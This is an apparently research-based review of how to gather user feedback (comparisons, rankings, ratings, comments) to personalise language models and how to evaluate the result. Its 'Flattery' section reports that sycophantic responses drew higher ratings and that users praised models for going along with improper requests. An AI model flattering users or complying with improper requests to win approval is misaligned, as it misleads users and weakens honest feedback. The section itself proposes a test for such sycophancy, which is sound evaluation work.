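A user might give a system a minute or two of feedback before losing interest. How much the system learns in that time depends on how long each answer takes, how reliable it is, and whether the user stays for the next question.

### How long answers take

People usually compare items faster than they rate them. In *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015), Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues report median times of 251 seconds for comparing taglines and 342 seconds for rating them. For judging the relevance of search results, the medians were 105 seconds by comparison and 185 by rating. In *To Rate or Not To Rate* (2021), people judging computer-generated gestures finished a page of comparisons about 6 seconds sooner than a page of ratings. The difference can disappear when reading takes up most of the time. The eight participants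 in *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) took about 10 seconds to rate an image caption, and comparing captions was not significantly faster.

Asking annotators for reasons as well as a choice can add little time. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025), annotators read two long answers to a difficult question about a document. Choosing between the answers took 419 seconds. When annotators also marked the passages they liked or disliked and ticked reasons for each, with an optional comment, the task took 455 seconds, or 9% more. Whitfill and Slocum's annotators reported a similar increase when they also stated how much they would pay for the better response.

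That 9% probably doesn't apply to short responses. Annotators marked about ten passages per pair and ticked almost four reasons for each. They could hardly have done this in 36 seconds, so they must have done much of the marking while reading. Someone choosing between two one-line dinner suggestions reads very little, so typing "too spicy for me" could double the time.

The extra detail helped with training. A language model revised each answer, fixing one disliked passage at a time, and CH-Wang and colleagues trained a small model to prefer each revision to the version before it. Human judges gave this model an Elo rating of 1634, compared with 1465 for one trained on plain choices. That gap means winning about 73% of direct comparisons, but its 95% interval runs from 4 to 247 points, so the true advantage could be slight. The training also pooled feedback from four annotators, so we can't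 tell from this result how well marked passages would fit a model to one person.

### Errors and drop-out

Shah and colleagues prove that the squared error in the estimated utilities is proportional to σ²d/n for both comparisons and ratings, though with different constants. Here σ² is the noise variance of one answer, d is the number of items and n is the number of answers. If each answer takes t seconds, the number of answers in a fixed time is proportional to 1/t, so the error is proportional to σ²t. Ignoring the constants, a format that takes twice as long per answer needs half the noise variance to give the same error.

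Comparisons are often faster and less noisy than ratings. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014) reports seven crowdsourcing experiments. Comparisons derived from ratings usually contained more errors than direct comparisons, which suggests that people don't compare two things by first scoring each one.

Some of those tasks, such as judging which cities are further apart, had right answers. For matters of taste, a better measure is how often the same person makes the same choice again, which was 68% of the time in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*. The study also discarded 151 of its 972 main judgements because of incomplete pairs, failed attention checks or other unusual behaviour. Real systems also get careless answers, but they usually have no attention checks to catch them.

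Paid participants have a reason to finish, so studies like these are a poor guide to drop-out. Suppose 5% of users leave at each question. Then 60% will complete ten comparisons and 81% will complete four rankings. But if 12% leave at each ranking, only 60% will complete all four, the same share as for ten comparisons. A developer can measure drop-out by logging the question at which each user leaves.

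### What a minute buys

*What Makes Sentences Semantically Related* (2021) describes best-worst scaling, in which people see four items and name the best and the worst. Their answers settle five of the six pairwise orders, all except the order of the middle two items. Under the Plackett-Luce model, when the user likes the four items about equally, these answers give as much information as about 3.6 pairwise comparisons. This is nearly as much as the 3.8 from a full ranking, which also requires the user to order the middle two.

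The table below converts these values to a rate per minute, assuming that a user takes 10 seconds to read a response and 5 seconds to make each choice. A full ranking of four responses requires three choices.

| Question | Worth in comparisons | Worth per minute, all responses new | Worth per minute, one already read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise comparison | 1 | 2.4 | 4.0 |
| Best of four | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.6 |
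| Best and worst of four | 3.6 | 4.3 | 5.4 |
| Full ranking of four | 3.8 | 4.2 | 5.1 |

Best-of-four choices do worst because the user reads four responses but names only the best. Naming the worst as well takes 5 more seconds and more than doubles the value of the answer. Pairwise comparisons do much better when one response carries over from the previous question, as often happens in UserAlign.

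The assumed times are guesses, though not unrealistic ones. *Crowdsourcing Relative Rankings of Multi-Word Expressions* (2022) uses a mean of 30 seconds for a task with four short phrases. The UserAlign sessions lasted 7.5 minutes on average, or about 25 seconds per comparison including the instructions. Choosing among four responses may also take longer than choosing between two. If each such choice took 10 seconds, best-worst scaling with one familiar response would yield 4.3 comparisons a minute, only slightly more than pairwise comparison.

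### Pairs or small sets

Pădurean and colleagues argue that comparing pairs is easier for users than picking the best response from a large pool, because each comparison is one small decision and picking from the pool means scanning all of it. They tested UserAlign with simulated users on pools of 1,000 responses. After ten comparisons, its choice beat the default response 91% of the time, compared with 76% for random pairs.

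Their objection to scanning a large pool doesn't apply to showing four responses at a time, a format they did not test. In the earlier dinner example, UserAlign needed two questions to settle on the risotto. If it had shown all four dishes and the user had picked the risotto, that one answer would have ruled out every combination of weights that favours another dish. The user would have read four dishes instead of three and made one decision instead of two.

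Small sets can also be less prone to error than pairs. Under the Plackett-Luce model, this user picks the risotto from the four dishes 64% of the time, but gives the expected answer to both pairwise questions only 53% of the time. This is a single example, and real users may make more mistakes when comparing four responses at once. Pairs also let the system adapt after every choice, and they fit better on a phone when the responses are long.

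Sets of four responses are at least practical. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and showed each person 20 prompts, with four responses to choose from for each prompt. They describe four as the usual maximum in preference datasets.

### When ratings and choices disagree

Mixing formats in one session can produce answers that seem to contradict each other. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) had crowd workers rate 1,000 responses from 1 to 7, and had others compare the same responses in 500 pairs. They then checked whether people chose the response with the higher rating.

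| Result for the pair | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Ratings and choices agree, including on ties | 40.6% |
| Tie in one format only | 45.0% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% |

The two formats gave different results on almost 60% of pairs, but most of these differences involved a tie. When both formats gave a winner, it was the same one about two-thirds of the time.

Some of the disagreement is also between people, because 13 annotators gave the ratings and another 13 made the comparisons. Bansal and colleagues measured how much people disagree within one format by checking one annotator's comparisons against the majority of three others. They gave a full point for a match and half a point when only one side called a tie. The score was 62.7%. The same scoring gives 40.6 + 45.0/2 = 63.1% for agreement between ratings and comparisons, so the formats disagree about as much as people do within one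 format. The two scores aren't exactly comparable, since both sides of the format comparison combine three annotators and should be steadier than one annotator alone.

Other evidence suggests that the format itself matters. When GPT-3.5-Turbo both rated and compared responses, its judgements agreed on only 42% of pairs, though it chose opposite winners in just 9%. When annotators rated two responses side by side, the ratings matched separate ratings on 42% of pairs, so seeing the alternative may change how people judge a response. In one example, annotators comparing two responses preferred the denser one, while those rating it alone marked it down for its density.

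In *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), a later study of LLM judges, adding a distracting feature such as an assertive tone reversed 35% of pairwise preferences but changed only 9% of absolute scores. This study doesn't replicate the result for people. The earlier *To Rate or Not To Rate* found only a moderate correlation (0.46) between people's ratings and pairwise scores of gestures.

The format used for evaluation can also affect which system seems best. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on ratings and another on comparisons, then used each to pick the best of 64 responses. When people judged the results by comparison, the model trained on comparisons improved the win rate by 11.2 points and the one trained on ratings improved it by 5.3. When people judged by rating, the gains were 4.3 points for the model trained on comparisons and 5.0 for the one trained on ratings.

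### Pooling answers from different formats

Suppose a user rates a risotto and a curry 4 out of 5 each, then picks the risotto when asked to choose between them. These answers are compatible, because a five-point scale is too coarse to show a small difference in preference. But a system that converts the ratings into a comparison will record a tie, and if it pools that tie with the user's choice, it will underestimate how much the user prefers the risotto.

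It is safer to give each format its own likelihood, with a multiplier for how consistent the user is in that format. Suppose the multiplier is 1 for direct choices and 0.5 for choices derived from ratings. If two options differ in utility by 1, the predicted chance that the user favours the better one is 73% for a direct choice and 62% for a derived one. A derived choice therefore changes the estimates less. A single user gives too few answers to fit these multipliers, so a developer would have to estimate them from many users who have answered in both formats.

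Multipliers don't help if people look for different qualities in each format, as in the example about density. *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (2020) gives a statistical test for whether direct comparisons and comparisons derived from ratings follow the same distribution. A developer could run it on pilot data before pooling the two kinds of data. If the distributions differ, the system can fit separate weights for each format and rely on the weights from the format closest to how people will use it, which may be ratings if the system returns a single response.

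### How much a comment adds to a choice

The survey *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* (2026) includes an analysis that seems to count against free text. It uses HelpSteer3, a public dataset in which several annotators judge each pair of responses, score them and explain their judgement in writing. The analysis estimates how many bits one annotator's feedback contains about which response the majority preferred. Most of this information comes from the annotator's choice, and the score and comment add only a little.

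However, the majority's preference is the wrong target for personalisation. Suppose three annotators choose at random. Each one's choice matches the majority 75% of the time, because it is in the minority only when both others disagree. The choice therefore carries 0.19 bits of information about the majority, even though nobody has a preference. A comment adds nothing to a prediction of the majority's choice, even if it describes its writer's taste perfectly, because it doesn't show how the other two chose.

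A personalised system has to predict how the same user will choose among other responses. If someone picks the curry over the steak and writes "I don't eat meat", the comment is redundant for that pair but helps predict their choices from every later menu. Similarly, the survey says that the value of each kind of feedback depends on what the developer wants to learn.

The analysis may also underestimate how informative the comments are, because it reduces each one to 384 numbers from a fixed sentence model, which may represent "too long" and "too short" almost identically. Even so, the comments carried 0.89 bits about how strong the annotator's preference was, beyond what the choice revealed. When the researchers shuffled the comments between annotators, the figure fell to about zero.

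### Combining answers by Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule can combine any formats for which the system has a likelihood, including rankings and comments.

Suppose a user wants either short answers or thorough ones, and both are equally likely before they give any feedback. The user picks the shorter of two responses, which has a probability of 0.73 if they want short answers and 0.27 if they want thorough ones. They also write "I don't have time to read much", which has probabilities of 0.30 and 0.03 in the same two cases.

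| | Wants short | Wants thorough |
|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Probability of the choice | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Probability of the comment | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| Product | 0.1095 | 0.00405 |
| Final probability | 96% | 4% |

The choice alone would give a 73% probability for "short", and the comment alone would give 91%. The choice multiplies the odds by 2.7 and the comment by 10, so together they give odds of 27 to 1.

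The comment affects the result more than the choice does here. If the user had picked the longer response and written the same comment, the result would still be 79% for "short". The comment's probabilities come from a language model's reading of it, so a developer should check them against users' later choices.

### When the comment only explains the choice

Multiplying the likelihoods of a user's choice and their written comment assumes that, once we know what the user wants, knowing the choice doesn't help us predict the comment. This is reasonable for a comment about the user's day, but wrong for "I picked this one because it's shorter", which someone is far more likely to write after picking the shorter response, whatever they usually want.

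The system then needs the probability of the comment given both the preference and the choice. Among people who picked the shorter response, those who usually want thorough answers might give this reason with probability 0.15, and those who want short answers with probability 0.30. The comment now multiplies the odds by 2 instead of 10, and the probability of "short" is 84% instead of 96%. If the comment is just "I liked the first one better", it is about equally likely under both preferences, so the probability stays at 73%.

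An explanation is more useful when the user's choice could have several reasons. For example, if a user picks a response that is shorter and uses bullet points, a comment can show whether they chose it for its brevity or its formatting.

When conditional probabilities are too hard to estimate, a developer can raise the comment's likelihood to a power between 0 and 1. A power of 0.3 turns the factor of 10 into 2, which again gives 84%. The developer can choose the power that gives the best predictions of users' later choices. The same problem arises when a user repeats a request. Treating five "shorter, please" messages as independent evidence would wrongly multiply the odds by 100,000.

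### CUPID

In *CUPID in the Model Zoo*, Nguyen, Liu and Senanayake (2026) avoid the problem differently. Their system, CUPID, helps a user find the language model that suits them best. In each round, two models respond to the user's prompt, and the user picks the better response and can add a comment such as "I need a cheap model".

CUPID applies Bayes' rule only to the choices. Another language model reads the comment and marks which of the available models fit it, and those models get a bonus when CUPID chooses the next pair to show. The bonus is capped and depends on how far apart the models' current scores are. The comment therefore never counts twice as evidence about the user's objectives, and a misread comment mainly wastes a question. However, CUPID doesn't learn directly from what the comment says about the user.

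The researchers tested CUPID with 20 simulated users choosing among 25 models, in four set-ups of five users each. The table shows the average number of rounds CUPID took to find a suitable model, and the cost in US cents of running the models.

| Set-up | Rounds with comments | Rounds without | Cost with comments | Cost without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 objectives, 2 suitable models | 2.2 | 4.2 | 5.6 | 6.0 |
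| 7 objectives, 10 suitable models | 1.0 | 1.6 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| 9 objectives, 2 suitable models | 2.0 | 2.0 | 7.0 | 2.2 |
| 5 objectives, 5 suitable models | 2.4 | 3.4 | 6.3 | 5.8 |

Both versions found a suitable model every time. Comments helped most in the first set-up, where each saved roughly one round. At that rate, a comment is worthwhile if writing it takes less time than reading and comparing two more responses. In the third set-up, comments saved no rounds and tripled the cost.

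The simulated users wrote unusually well-informed comments, because the language model playing them had access to the specifications of all 25 models. Nguyen and colleagues also tried misleading, repetitive and meaningless comments, and CUPID still found better models than a method based on Arena's. In a blinded study with 51 people, participants generally preferred CUPID's final choice to the Arena-based method's. The study didn't compare CUPID with and without comments, so the evidence that comments help comes from the simulations.

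CUPID also asks the user for an initial direction, because at the start it has no basis for choosing one model over another. After that, it may be best to ask for a choice before a comment. In *Active Learning for Coreference Resolution using Discrete Annotation* (2020), annotators identifying phrases that refer to the same thing answered a more open question faster if they had first answered a yes-or-no question about a pair of phrases. Similarly, a user who has just compared two responses has already thought about how they differ.

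### Choices with written reasons

Researchers could use Community Alignment, a dataset released by Zhang, Milli and colleagues, to measure how much comments help in personalising a model to individual users. It contains 233,319 choices among four responses, made by 3,603 annotators in five countries. Annotators explained 44% of the choices in writing. The median annotator made 67 choices, compared with 19 in PRISM, and at least ten people answered each of 2,582 prompts.

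A researcher could fit a model to an annotator's first 50 choices, with and without the explanations, and see which version better predicts the remaining choices. This would test the explanations against the same annotator's later choices instead of a majority vote. The overlapping prompts would also show whether the explanations help on questions where people disagree.

Ranking similar responses or commenting on them reveals little about the user, so a developer should vary the responses before making the questions more complex. Language models tend to write similar responses. For their dataset, Zhang and colleagues therefore had one model write several at once and told it to represent diverse values. In their tests, this raised the share of four-response sets with at least one response reflecting traditional values from 15% to 60%. An LLM judge then picked the responses that best matched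 a given set of values. Models fine-tuned on its choices from ordinary sets were hardly better at expressing those values than before, while those trained on the varied sets beat the original model in roughly 70 to 90% of comparisons.

### Which format to start with

The table below suggests a starting point for common cases. "Evidence" means someone has tested or proved that the format works for that purpose, and "reasoning" means the suggestion rests on calculations or examples.

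| Goal | Users | Questions for each user | Format | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick a response from a varied pool | One | About 10 | Pairs chosen using earlier answers | Evidence: UserAlign's study of 960 people |
| Pick a short response quickly | One | 2 to 5 | Best and worst of four | Reasoning |
| Replace a pool with nothing suitable | One | 1 | A comment, then new responses | Reasoning |
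| Learn preferences for later requests | One | About 5 minutes | An interview with easy questions and room for detail | Evidence: small groups of users |
| Find a suitable language model | One | 2 to 5 | Pairs with optional comments | Evidence: simulated users |
| Improve long answers for everyone | Several | As many as the budget allows | A choice, marked passages and reasons | Evidence: four annotators, pooled |
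| Discover types of user | Many | 1 | Best of three or more, from varied sets | Evidence: a proof and a small simulation |
| Discover types of user | Many | Several | Different pairs, stored with a user number | Reasoning |
| Find a starting point for new users | Many | 2 or more | Repeated pairs, stored with a user number | Evidence: a proof, which ignores fatigue |

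## Checking whether richer feedback improved the fit to the user

Rankings and comments ask more of users than pairwise comparisons do, so a developer who adds them should check that users get better responses in return. Suppose the developer wants to know whether to add a comment box to a system that uses pairwise comparisons. A fair test could run like this:

1. Each user spends three minutes choosing between pairs, and another three minutes choosing between pairs and commenting on them. The order is random, and the two sessions use different prompts.
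2. The system learns from each session separately.
3. The user makes several new requests. For each one, they see a response based on the plain choices, one based on the choices with comments, and one from the model without personalisation. The responses have no labels and appear in random order.
4. The user ranks the three responses, and can declare ties or say that none is good enough.

Sessions should be equally long for each feedback format, because asking the same number of questions in each favours the richer one. Naming the best and worst of four responses, for example, gives the system more information than a pairwise comparison but takes longer.

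The requests have to be new because a system could otherwise do well by remembering which dinners the user liked. Some should be on other subjects, to show whether a comment about one answer has affected answers it doesn't concern. The person who gave the feedback should make the final choice, as in UserAlign's human study, because nobody else knows their taste as well. Comparing with the unpersonalised response shows whether either kind of feedback helped.

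If the responses based on comments really win 60% of the time, such a test needs about 195 independent choices to have an 80% chance of detecting the preference at the usual 5% significance level. If they win 55% of the time, it needs about 780. Ten choices from one person provide less information than one choice from each of ten people, because one person's choices tend to go the same way. If the correlation between one person's choices is 0.2, the developer would need about 55 users making ten choices each to have the same chance of detecting the 60% win rate.

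### Scoring on held-out comparisons

It takes less work to set aside some of each user's comparisons and count how many the system predicts correctly. Ma and colleagues score reward models this way on their benchmark.

Testing with comparisons can favour methods trained on comparisons, because the test repeats their training task. These methods may even score better by learning habits that aren't preferences, such as picking the response on the left. Similarly, Bansal and colleagues found that training on comparisons had a clear advantage only when people also judged the results by comparison.

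Held-out comparisons can also understate how much a comment helps. Suppose a user writes "I'm allergic to nuts", and nuts are the deciding factor in 2 of 100 test pairs. A system that ignores the comment would get one of those two right on average by guessing, so using the comment adds only one percentage point to its accuracy, even though the comment matters far more than that to the user. The test pairs also contain only ready-made responses, so a system gets no credit for using the comment to write something better than either.

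One precaution is to score the system on a measure it wasn't trained on. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) describes a ranking model trained on ROUGE-L, which measures how much a text overlaps with a reference text. The researchers also report BLEU to check that the model hadn't merely learned to score well on ROUGE-L. BLEU also measures overlap, though, so this is only a partial check.

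Another precaution is to have the system write a response instead of choosing one. *Towards Natural Personalization* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models given long conversation histories followed the users' preferences. On four-option multiple-choice questions, most models scored far above the 25% expected from guessing. When the same options appeared one at a time as true-or-false questions, scores fell much closer to chance. The researchers suspect that the models had been picking the odd one out, which they could do without knowing what the user liked.

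A held-out score should also be judged against a realistic ceiling. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When Personalization Meets Reality*, point out that personalisation can improve on a shared model only up to the limit set by the user's own consistency. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people who were asked again made the same choice 68% of the time. If their errors on the two occasions were independent, a perfect model of these users could predict at most 80% of their choices, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. An improvement from 65% to 70% would then close a third of the gap to that ceiling.

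### Predicted win rates

Some researchers use old comparisons to predict how users would judge responses they have never seen. Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026), in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, fitted a model of choice to 115,396 Arena votes. They then simulated users with different tastes and had ten language models answer the same prompts. Picking the best of the ten answers for each user had a predicted win rate of 65% against always using Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model on average, compared with 54% for picking by the prompt alone. A system that learned each simulated user's taste from 40 comparisons closed 58% of the gap in average utility between picking by the prompt alone and picking the best answer for each user.

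These figures are useful for comparing strategies, but no human voted on the results. The researchers also treated every vote as if it came from a different person. They acknowledge that, as a result, some of the variation they attribute to differences between users may be one user's taste varying from vote to vote. If so, knowing the user would help less than the figures suggest.

Predictions of this kind are least reliable when a method changes responses in ways that were rare in the original votes. Fradkin and colleagues also described each simulated user's preferences in Gemini's prompt, which gave a predicted win rate of 68%. But links accounted for 42% of the gain over a fresh answer without the description. Only 4% of the responses in the Arena data contained links, so the data offered little evidence of how people would react to many more of them. The same problem could affect a test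 of comments, because users often write comments to ask for something the existing responses lack.

### Whether comments help to fix problems

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, tested comments more directly. They took 1,000 complaints from real conversations and had a large model (Gemini 3 Flash) and a small one (Qwen3-8B) revise each criticised response twice, once with the user's comment and once without it. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then read the comment and checked whether each revision addressed it.

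They also ran a version with known errors. They took good answers to 500 difficult questions and had a model insert an error in each, such as by swapping cause and effect or leaving out an essential step. The same model wrote short, casual complaints, such as "Other way around, X causes Y."

Gemini 3.1 Pro also picked the better of the two revisions. For this task, it saw the conversation but not the comment. The last column below covers only cases where the revision that used the comment fixed the problem and the other did not, so a good judge should nearly always prefer the revision that fixed it.

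| Data and model | Fixed without the comment | Fixed with the comment | Judge preferred the only revision that fixed the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real complaints, large model | 70% | 89% | 34% |
| Real complaints, small model | 26% | 53% | 54% |
| Planted errors, large model | 86% | 96% | 55% |
| Planted errors, small model | 49% | 81% | 81% |

Comments helped both models, and they helped the small one more. Even vague comments were useful for fixing planted errors. The small model fixed about 60% of them when told only that something was wrong, and 66% when told what the problem was but not how to solve it.

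The judge often missed these improvements. In 63% of the last column's cases for the large model's revisions of real responses, it preferred the revision that had failed to fix the problem. Across all the real complaints, it preferred the large model's revision made without the comment 55% of the time and the one made with the comment 33%. A developer who relied on this judge would conclude that comments make responses worse.

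Don-Yehiya and colleagues suggest that a model has trouble recognising a solution it couldn't have found itself. To test this, they had Gemini 3 Flash compare the small model's revisions of responses that contained planted errors. Gemini chose the corrected revision 88% of the time when it had been able to fix the same error without a comment, but only 72% of the time when it had needed the comment. They also found that revisions made without a comment contained more style changes, such as new formatting, which the judge tended to favour.

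For real complaints, the automatic check of whether a problem had been fixed agreed poorly with a human annotator. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.24. Some of the revisions counted as successful may therefore have failed, and the judge may have been right to reject them. The check was much more reliable for planted errors, with a kappa of 0.81, and the judge still missed nearly half of the large model's corrections of those errors. The evidence that the judge makes mistakes is fairly strong, but the exact figures for real complaints are uncertain.

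The other limit matters more for personalisation. Before the experiment, the researchers used a model to remove comments that reflected one user's taste or circumstances. Their example is a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. This filtering left 47.9% of the complaints. The study therefore shows that comments help correct errors that would matter to anyone, but not that they help a system learn one person's taste. An LLM judge that hasn't seen the comment would probably do even worse on matters of taste, since nothing in a good pasta recipe shows that this user wanted a vegan one.

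### Why an earlier study found comments less useful

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, reached a less favourable conclusion. They also looked at responses that users had complained about, and had GPT-4o-mini write two new versions of each, one using the original response and the user's comment and the other answering the request from scratch. A reward model scored the comment-based version higher only 19% of the time when given just the original request, and 48% of the time when also given the comment.

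That difference shows how much the judgement depends on what the judge knows. But even when the reward model was given the comment, it didn't favour the version that used it. One reason may be that only this version started from the criticised response, which usually came from a much weaker model, and may have kept some of that response's faults. Don-Yehiya and colleagues avoided this problem by giving the model the criticised response in both conditions.

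Liu and colleagues then trained two small models on 20,000 of the new responses. In three of four cases, models trained on the versions that used comments scored higher on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short questions, than models trained on answers written from scratch. They scored lower in all four cases on WildBench, which has longer and more detailed requests. The researchers suggest that these models learn to guess at unstated wishes and so follow detailed instructions less closely.

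The two studies are easier to reconcile if a comment mainly improves responses for its author. Liu and colleagues kept the comments about taste, so their training data would have included cases like the vegan pasta. A model trained on such cases may offer vegan recipes to people who didn't ask for them. This is a good reason to sort everyone's comments before training a shared model on them, but it has little bearing on using a comment for its own author.

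### Judgements by people other than the user

Human judges don't solve the problem if they aren't the users. *PersonaFeedback* (Tao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 8,298 pairs of responses. Nine people read an invented user's profile and chose the response that suited it better, and the researchers discarded pairs on which the nine agreed too little. This makes the answers more reliable but probably also removes cases that only the user could decide.

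Zhang, Liu and August (2026), in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, used a model to infer facts and preferences about 47 users from their real past conversations. Three people and five language models then judged which of these should affect the answer to a new prompt. Each person marked about 20% as relevant, while the language models marked 40 to 60%.

In one example, a small model treated a user's creativity as relevant to a simple factual question because it could relate the answer to creative work. A system that reasons like this will bring up personal details when they aren't wanted, and a judge that reasons the same way will reward it for doing so.

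The language models agreed with one another (average kappa 0.60) more than the people did (0.43), but agreement between people and models was only 0.30. Taking a vote among several models wouldn't solve the problem, because they share the same bias. Training on human judgements helped more, raising the share of a small model's selections that people also considered relevant from 27% to 61%.

The researchers then had the five models write responses using only attributes that people had marked as relevant. Human raters judged 54.6% of these personalised responses equal to or worse than a generic one, and even the best models scored only slightly above neutral on average. LLM judges gave higher scores than people did, and even the best judge's scores had a correlation of only about 0.37 with the human ratings. Several LLM judges also favoured responses that mentioned the user's details openly,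 for example with "Given your interest in machine learning", but such mentions made little difference to the human raters.

These raters hadn't taken part in the original conversations, so they may have missed adjustments that the users would have appreciated. The study gives good reason to doubt LLM judges, but it can't show how often the users themselves would have preferred the generic response.

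### What simulated users can and cannot show

Simulated users are cheap, can answer many questions without fatigue, and have true preferences that the developer knows. They are therefore useful for checking whether a system can recover a known preference, how many answers it needs and how quickly it adapts when the preference changes. A system that fails when users give clear, consistent answers is unlikely to work with real users.

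Success with simulated users is harder to interpret. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) reports a large gap between real users and 24 simulators on coding and writing tasks. According to *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026), several studies have found that language models playing users write in a predictable, cooperative and well-organised way.

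*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares messages from simulated and real customers. Only 1.0% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 15.3% of real customers' messages. Another simulator included nearly twice as many specific details, such as ID numbers, in each message as people did. The researchers conclude that simulated users create an "easy mode" for the systems they test.

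Testing with simulated users can overstate the value of comments compared with choices or rankings. Suppose a simulated user has one of eight hidden descriptions, such as "likes concise, casual answers for beginners". Even if its choices always match that description, the system needs at least three pairwise choices to identify it. But the simulated user can repeat the whole description in a single comment, whereas a real person might only write "bit long".

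Guo and colleagues found that models followed preferences best when users stated them directly. They used language models to generate histories for 100 invented users, who expressed the same preferences in four ways: directly, in passing, through metaphors or rhetorical questions, and gradually by describing their experiences. Models did noticeably less well when users only implied a preference, and the drop was especially clear for GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini. Because the histories are synthetic, the size of the effect may be different for real users.

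A developer can make a simulation more realistic by giving the simulator examples of a person's past choices instead of a description of their taste, and by limiting its comments to the length of real ones. Making about half of the comments vague also helps, since Li, Pan and colleagues found a similar share in real feedback. If comments then lose their advantage, they probably won't help real users much.

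Simulated users can also choose more consistently than real people do. Dong and colleagues point out that the simulated users in two of their three datasets are perfectly consistent. Developers can easily add random errors to the choices, because the Bradley-Terry and Plackett-Luce models specify how often errors should occur. No similar formula exists for realistic comments, so the developer needs at least a small sample of comments from real people.

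### Factual accuracy

A user can prefer a personalised response that is worse for them, so the developer has to check for harm separately. Some users may not notice or mind a loss of accuracy. In the model that Fradkin and colleagues fitted to Arena votes, 16% of users gave no weight to accuracy. A language model scored the accuracy, and scoring errors may explain some of this result. Picking the best answer for each user also meant using models that averaged 63 on standard tests, compared with 70 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

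Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *When Personalization Misleads*, found that models answered fewer factual questions correctly as more of a user's history went into the prompt. In a simulation, small language models played students who asked a larger model 100 factual questions. The simulated students' final answers were 10.5% less accurate on average when the larger model had a user's history.

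The researchers also tested a fix that uses a model's internal activity to estimate whether the history is interfering with a factual answer and, if so, reduces or removes the history's influence. With Llama-3.1-8B and one way of retrieving past conversations, accuracy on factual questions rose from 8.8% to 80.4%, while accuracy on personal questions hardly changed (35.6% to 34.8%). The benchmark is designed to expose this kind of error, so 8.8% isn't typical of ordinary use.

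Training on one person's preferences can have a similar drawback. Dong and colleagues fine-tuned reward models for individual users and found that performance on tests of safety and reasoning fell by up to 20%. The decline was large in the two datasets where users often disagreed. In the third, where they mostly agreed, performance changed little, but there was also little to gain from personalisation.

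To check for this, a developer can ask the same factual questions with and without the user's profile or adapter. Suppose that, of 200 answers, 12 change from right to wrong and 4 from wrong to right. Accuracy has fallen by 4 percentage points, but a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 8% of the time, so the developer should test more questions before drawing a conclusion.

### Flattery

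The final blind choice is a poor test for flattery because people tend to like being flattered. In PRISM-X, more sycophantic conversations received slightly higher ratings. Liu and colleagues found that users in real conversations often praised a model for going along with improper requests. A system that treats all praise as a sign of a good response would learn to go along with such requests more often.

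Neither study shows whether comments or rankings lead to more flattery than pairwise comparisons. A developer can test this by asking the model to assess the same argument twice, once with the user agreeing with it and once with the user disagreeing. The tone may reasonably change, but the verdict should not. If the verdict changes more often after training on comments than after training on pairwise comparisons, the comments have probably made the model more sycophantic.

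### Stereotyped inferences

Zhang and colleagues found that models often infer too much from little evidence. They examined 1,225 inferred attributes that human annotators were unsure about, and a language model classed 53.9% of them as overgeneralisations. For example, one model had inferred from a single translation request that someone was learning French. In another 16.1%, the model making the inference had confused the task with the user, for example by treating the experience in a fictional cover letter as the user's own.

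These errors aren't necessarily based on stereotypes, but a system that turns one clue into a lasting trait could easily produce stereotypes. To test for them directly, a developer can change one fact in a user's profile, such as age or nationality, and leave the rest the same. If the user's stated preferences already settle what they want for dinner, changing their nationality shouldn't change the suggestion.

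Checking each inference before storing it can prevent some of these errors. Zhang and colleagues trained a small model on human judgements to do this, and it caught 93% of the inferences that people considered doubtful or wrong. About four in ten of its warnings were false alarms, but these only make the system reconsider a sound inference. In a small test with 250 inferences, the share that people accepted rose from 58% to more than 90% after the original model revised the flagged ones.

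### Uneven gains

Average accuracy can rise even when predictions get worse for some users. If seven users gain 4 points and an eighth loses 12, the average still rises by 2. In one of Dong and colleagues' datasets, seven simulated users had fairly similar tastes, but the eighth agreed with the majority only 33% of the time. A single model for everyone predicted this user's choices badly. Training a separate model for each user solved the problem, but a model that combined shared and individual preferences solved it only partly, despite having the best average accuracy.

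A developer should therefore report both the average result and how many users do worse with personalisation than without it. With only ten test choices per person, each user's win rate has a standard error of about 16 points, so some users will seem worse off by chance. Grouping users, for example by how often they agree with the majority, gives steadier figures. If the feedback comes from a comment box, it also makes sense to compare people who write long comments with those who write short ones, and native speakers with people writing in a second language. People who struggle to put a preference into words may do better with rankings.
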